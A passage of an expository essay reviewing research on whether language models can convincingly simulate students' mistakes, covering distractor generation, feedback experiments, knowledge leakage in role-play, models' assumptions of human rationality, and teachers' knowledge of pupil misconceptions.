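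These models work out the correct answer before they produce the mistake, at least in their written reasoning. It is less clear that having the correct answer makes their mistakes more realistic. When Zengaffinen and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt, the share of the human-written distractors that DeepSeek reproduced rose from 0.52 to 0.56. They report this as a significant improvement, but each figure has a margin of error of 0.03. A prompt that told the model which steps to follow reached 0.55, which they didn't count as significant.

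Another reason a test writer needs the correct answer is that a distractor has to be wrong. The smaller-from-larger rule gives the right answer to some problems, so a test writer who applied it without checking could list that answer among the wrong ones. DeepSeek often listed correct answers as distractors when it had to answer without reasoning. On average, 0.39 of its three distractors per question were correct, compared with 0.02 when it could reason first. Only predicting what a child will write doesn't require this check.

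Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, used a method that works in both directions, from a wrong answer to a misconception and back. Suppose the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 17 − (−10) = 27. The method then has four steps:

1. A model receives the question and the correct answer, and proposes wrong answers, such as 17.
2. A second model infers a misconception that would explain 17, perhaps that the range is the largest number in the list.
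3. A third model plays a student with that misconception and answers the question.
4. If the student's answer is 17 again, the example gets extra weight in the training data. If it is 27, the program discards the example.

A vague misconception, such as "doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest", usually fails the test in the last step because it could lead to many different answers. Ross and Andreas trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting examples, which include no real pupils' errors. The model's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.4% at picking the answer that a pupil with a given misconception would choose. The method uses the correct answer to prompt the first model and to discard simulated students who accidentally got the question right, but not to compare the misconception with the wrong answer.

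The same paper compares how well models solve the questions with how well they play a mistaken pupil. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

| Model | Solves the question | Chooses the mistaken pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

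The two models that solved the questions best were also much better at playing the pupil, which is evidence against the idea that knowing the answer always makes a model worse at playing a mistaken person. But stronger models are better at nearly everything, including understanding a description of a misconception, so the table can't show that knowing the correct answers itself helped.

The descriptions may partly explain the gap between the two columns. Zengaffinen and colleagues took questions from the same collection, told DeepSeek which error to make, and checked its answers by hand. The answers were consistent with the error 92% of the time, but matched the distractor that the collection lists for that error only 62% of the time. A capable model can evidently follow most error rules when someone describes them.

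### Keeping a misconception when a teacher objects

Following an error rule once is easier than holding on to it in a conversation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters. They gave each model a problem and a wrong answer, told it that it was a student who believed the answer was correct, and added a comment from the teacher. There were three kinds of comment, none of which revealed the correct answer:

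- *Targeted* feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer. For 63, the teacher might explain why one can't swap the digits when the top one is smaller.
- *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, such as forgetting to reduce the next digit after borrowing.
- *Generic* feedback says only that the answer is wrong and asks the student to try again.

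A student with a real misconception should mostly change to the correct answer after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues write F_T, F_M and F_G for the proportion of cases in which the model changes to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. They then define the *Selective Flip Score* as

F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

The score is 1 if the model always corrects itself after targeted feedback and never after other kinds of feedback. It is 0 if the kind of feedback makes no difference. The table shows results for two of the models on problems from *MalruleLib*, the collection of error rules.

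| Model | Targeted (F_T) | Misaligned (F_M) | Generic (F_G) | Selective Flip Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems, even when the prompt asked it to consider whether the feedback fitted its approach. Llama's score of 0.10 also makes the right feedback seem to matter more than it does. The score equals (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G), which for Llama is 0.02 + 0.08, so most of it comes from the difference between a specific comment and a vague one, and very little from whether the comment addresses the student's actual misconception.

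Do and colleagues conclude that the models solve the problem again using what they know. In one example, the model played a student who had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The teacher gave misaligned feedback about splitting up the expression inside the bars. The model replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, which was the right correction, but the teacher hadn't mentioned it.

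One weakness of the test is that the models were given only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, and several misconceptions can lead to the same answer. A model that hasn't identified the misconception it is supposed to have can't distinguish relevant feedback from irrelevant feedback. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the models to explain the wrong answer before hearing from the teacher. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, but abandoned it just as readily.

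The study includes no real pupils, so it is also unclear how one would score. Some children would surely remember to borrow if a teacher told them that 63 was wrong. Others might try something else and get a new wrong answer, as one would expect from VanLehn's account of pupils patching a gap in their procedure. A new wrong answer doesn't lower the score, but when the researchers later wrote training examples of good behaviour, they allowed only pushback, confusion or sticking to the original answer after misaligned or generic feedback.

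Do and colleagues also report that more capable models have lower scores. They measure capability by F_G, how often a model finds the correct answer after generic feedback. The score subtracts half of F_G, so it would tend to fall as F_G rises anyway. But the pattern also reflects a real difference between models, because a model that can't solve a problem can't switch to the right answer after a vague comment.

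Qwen3 4B's score rose by 0.56 on the *MalruleLib* problems and by 0.25 on a set of multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on examples of students who respond selectively. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.45 and 0.09. Models trained on one set also improved on the other, so they hadn't just memorised the examples.

The fine-tuned models still mostly gave the correct answer after targeted feedback, so they had retained it and learned when to withhold it. This makes them more like Yudkowsky's actress than the original chatbots were. But they learned this behavior from their training examples, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only to predict real pupils would also retain the correct answer.

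### Competence that leaks into the role

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this difficulty the *competence paradox*. Developers train a model to be good at nearly everything, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. They say a simulated student must make its mistake consistently on the problems where the misconception applies, its errors and explanations must follow from the same gap in its knowledge throughout a conversation, and on other problems it must perform at the level of the pupil it represents.

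Their paper proposes a framework and contains no experiments. The claim that models can't unknow things seems reasonable for models that are only given a role in a prompt. It is more doubtful for models that are trained further, since fine-tuning on a single algebra misconception made models worse at solving equations correctly, though possibly without erasing what they knew.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* provides some evidence from 130 conversations between trainee or working teachers and simulated pupils, which included 3,339 pupil replies. The pupils' instructions described their misconceptions, unlike those in Do and colleagues' test. In the task on subtraction with borrowing, 66.9% of the departures from the pupil's profile consisted of knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had. The share was 55.4% for a fifth-grade science task and 36.5% for first-grade addition. In a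 further 8% to 12% of departures, the pupil showed too much insight into its own thinking, for example by recognising its misconception.

These percentages describe the kinds of failure, not how often simulated pupils fail, because the researchers chose only conversations that contained at least one failure. They do show that the failures aren't symmetrical. If the models were just bad at playing a role, one would expect the simulated pupils to show too little knowledge about as often as too much.

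The researchers then recreated some of the moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked knowledge. When they gave it only the teacher's question, it leaked again in 61.7% of the subtraction trials and 21.6% of the science trials. When they also replayed the conversation that had led up to the question, these rates rose to 88.3% and 37.3%. Testing with a single question may therefore make a simulated pupil look more faithful than it would be in a lesson.

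In these trials, more capable models generally leaked less, whereas in Do and colleagues' experiment they corrected themselves more. The difference may be because the instructions here described what the pupil didn't know, and stronger models are better at following instructions. High reasoning effort had mixed results, with GPT-5.5 leaking slightly less on single questions but more in conversations. A model that starts by solving the problem, as DeepSeek and GLM usually did, already has the correct answer when it tries to write as someone who doesn't know it.

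Training a model on real people's records seems to work better than describing them in a prompt. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to imitate each of 30 chess players from Lichess, and it matched 23% of their moves. Maia-2, which uses only a rating to represent a player's ability, matched 45%. A language model that the researchers trained first on many players and then on the individual matched 51%. GPT-5.4's low score could reflect weak chess as much as excessive competence, but the trained simulators also imitated learners better than it did in school mathematics and in English essays by foreign learners.

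### Expecting people to be rational

The same tendency appears in models that predict people's choices without playing a role. By a simple standard in economics, a rational person chooses the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so by this standard one should prefer it to a certain $45, but many people would take the $45.

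Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value than people's actual choices were, both when the models simulated a person and when they predicted one.

Liu, Geng and colleagues also found that people tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, and that models and people draw very similar conclusions from other people's decisions. The models may therefore have learned from human text how people *expect* others to behave, rather than working out the rational choice and failing to set it aside. In that case, their error would itself be a human misconception about other people. It would fit Kulveit's account at least as well as Yudkowsky's, and it would resemble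 the mistakes that Saxe used to argue against simulation theory.

These models are now about two years old. In the Digital Trends news story *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, Priyadarshini reports a later study in which newer chatbots made the same kind of error about situations where the best choice depends on what others do.

In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models a wide range of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, the large advanced models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers rather than more rational ones. These experiments tested the models' own answers, not their predictions of other people's. Still, if a model's own answer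 influences its prediction, we would expect it to overestimate people's rationality mainly on questions about beliefs, which include misconceptions.

### What teachers know about their pupils' mistakes

Like the models that simulate students, teachers know the subject and have to anticipate people who don't. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, Sadler and Sonnert (2016) describe a study they published with colleagues in 2013, in which 181 American science teachers took the same multiple-choice test as their seventh- and eighth-grade pupils. For each question, the teachers also predicted which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

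One question asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns away. 17% of pupils chose the correct answer, that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. Twelve of the twenty questions had a dominant wrong answer like this one.

*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 78 biology teachers and 29 questions. The table shows how often each combination of knowledge occurred. For the first study, it includes only the twelve questions with a dominant wrong answer.

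| The teacher | Physical science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly and names pupils' favourite wrong answer | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| Answers correctly but doesn't name it | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Answers wrongly but names it | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Answers wrongly and doesn't name it | 15.5% | 6% |

When the teachers knew the correct answer, they named the pupils' favourite wrong answer only about half the time in both studies. Guessing among the four wrong options would succeed a quarter of the time. Knowing the subject is clearly not enough to know how pupils will go wrong. (The biology percentages need some caution. The same paper gives teachers an average of 31% for naming the favourite wrong answer and a maximum of 41%, but the shares in the table add up to 47.6%.)

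The third row is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's side than it looks, because the format of the test almost guarantees that few teachers will appear in it. Teachers almost never knew the pupils' mistake without also knowing the truth, and Sadler and Sonnert conclude that knowledge of the subject is necessary for knowledge of pupils' misconceptions. But most of the physical science teachers who answered a question wrongly chose the pupils' favourite wrong answer themselves. A teacher who believes that all the wax drips down can't also name this as the most popular *wrong* answer. To appear in the third row, as Chen, Sonnert and colleagues point out, a teacher has to choose some other, unusual wrong answer.

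If the researchers had instead asked which answer most pupils would choose, the teacher who believed that the wax drips down could have given their own answer and been right about the pupils, which is exactly Kulveit's case. The researchers counted such a teacher as knowing neither the science nor what pupils think.

Both studies also found that, on questions with a strong misconception, pupils learned more when the teacher knew both the correct answer and the common mistake. This is a good reason for teachers to learn both, but helping a pupil correct a mistake is a different task from predicting it.

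Knowing a subject well may even make it harder to reproduce a beginner's misconceptions. Education researchers use the term *expert blind spot* for experts' tendency to teach from their own understanding and overlook what beginners find difficult. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues cite a survey of 30 elementary school teachers in which a third couldn't give a single example of a misconception from their own classes. If experts overestimate how much others know, as Goldman's point about knowledge suggests, they will predict correct answers too often.

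Suppose again that 60% of pupils write 63, 30% write 57 and 10% write something else. A predictor that knows these proportions but gives its own answer, 57, a weight of one-fifth would assign probabilities of 0.48 to 63, 0.44 to 57 and 0.08 to the rest. This would add about 0.04 nats per question to its loss. If it knew that a child always wrote 63, the same weighting would give 63 a probability of only 0.8 and add about 0.22 nats. Training on real pupils' answers would push the weight towards zero, but a chatbot that is only told to act as a pupil gets no such correction.

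When a simulated student is told only that 63 is wrong and replies with 57, the model must have had the correct answer or been able to work it out. This is evidence that the correct answer is available to the model and interferes with the role, but not that the model needed it to play the child. The researchers had supplied the 63, and the model stopped acting like the child because it had access to 57.
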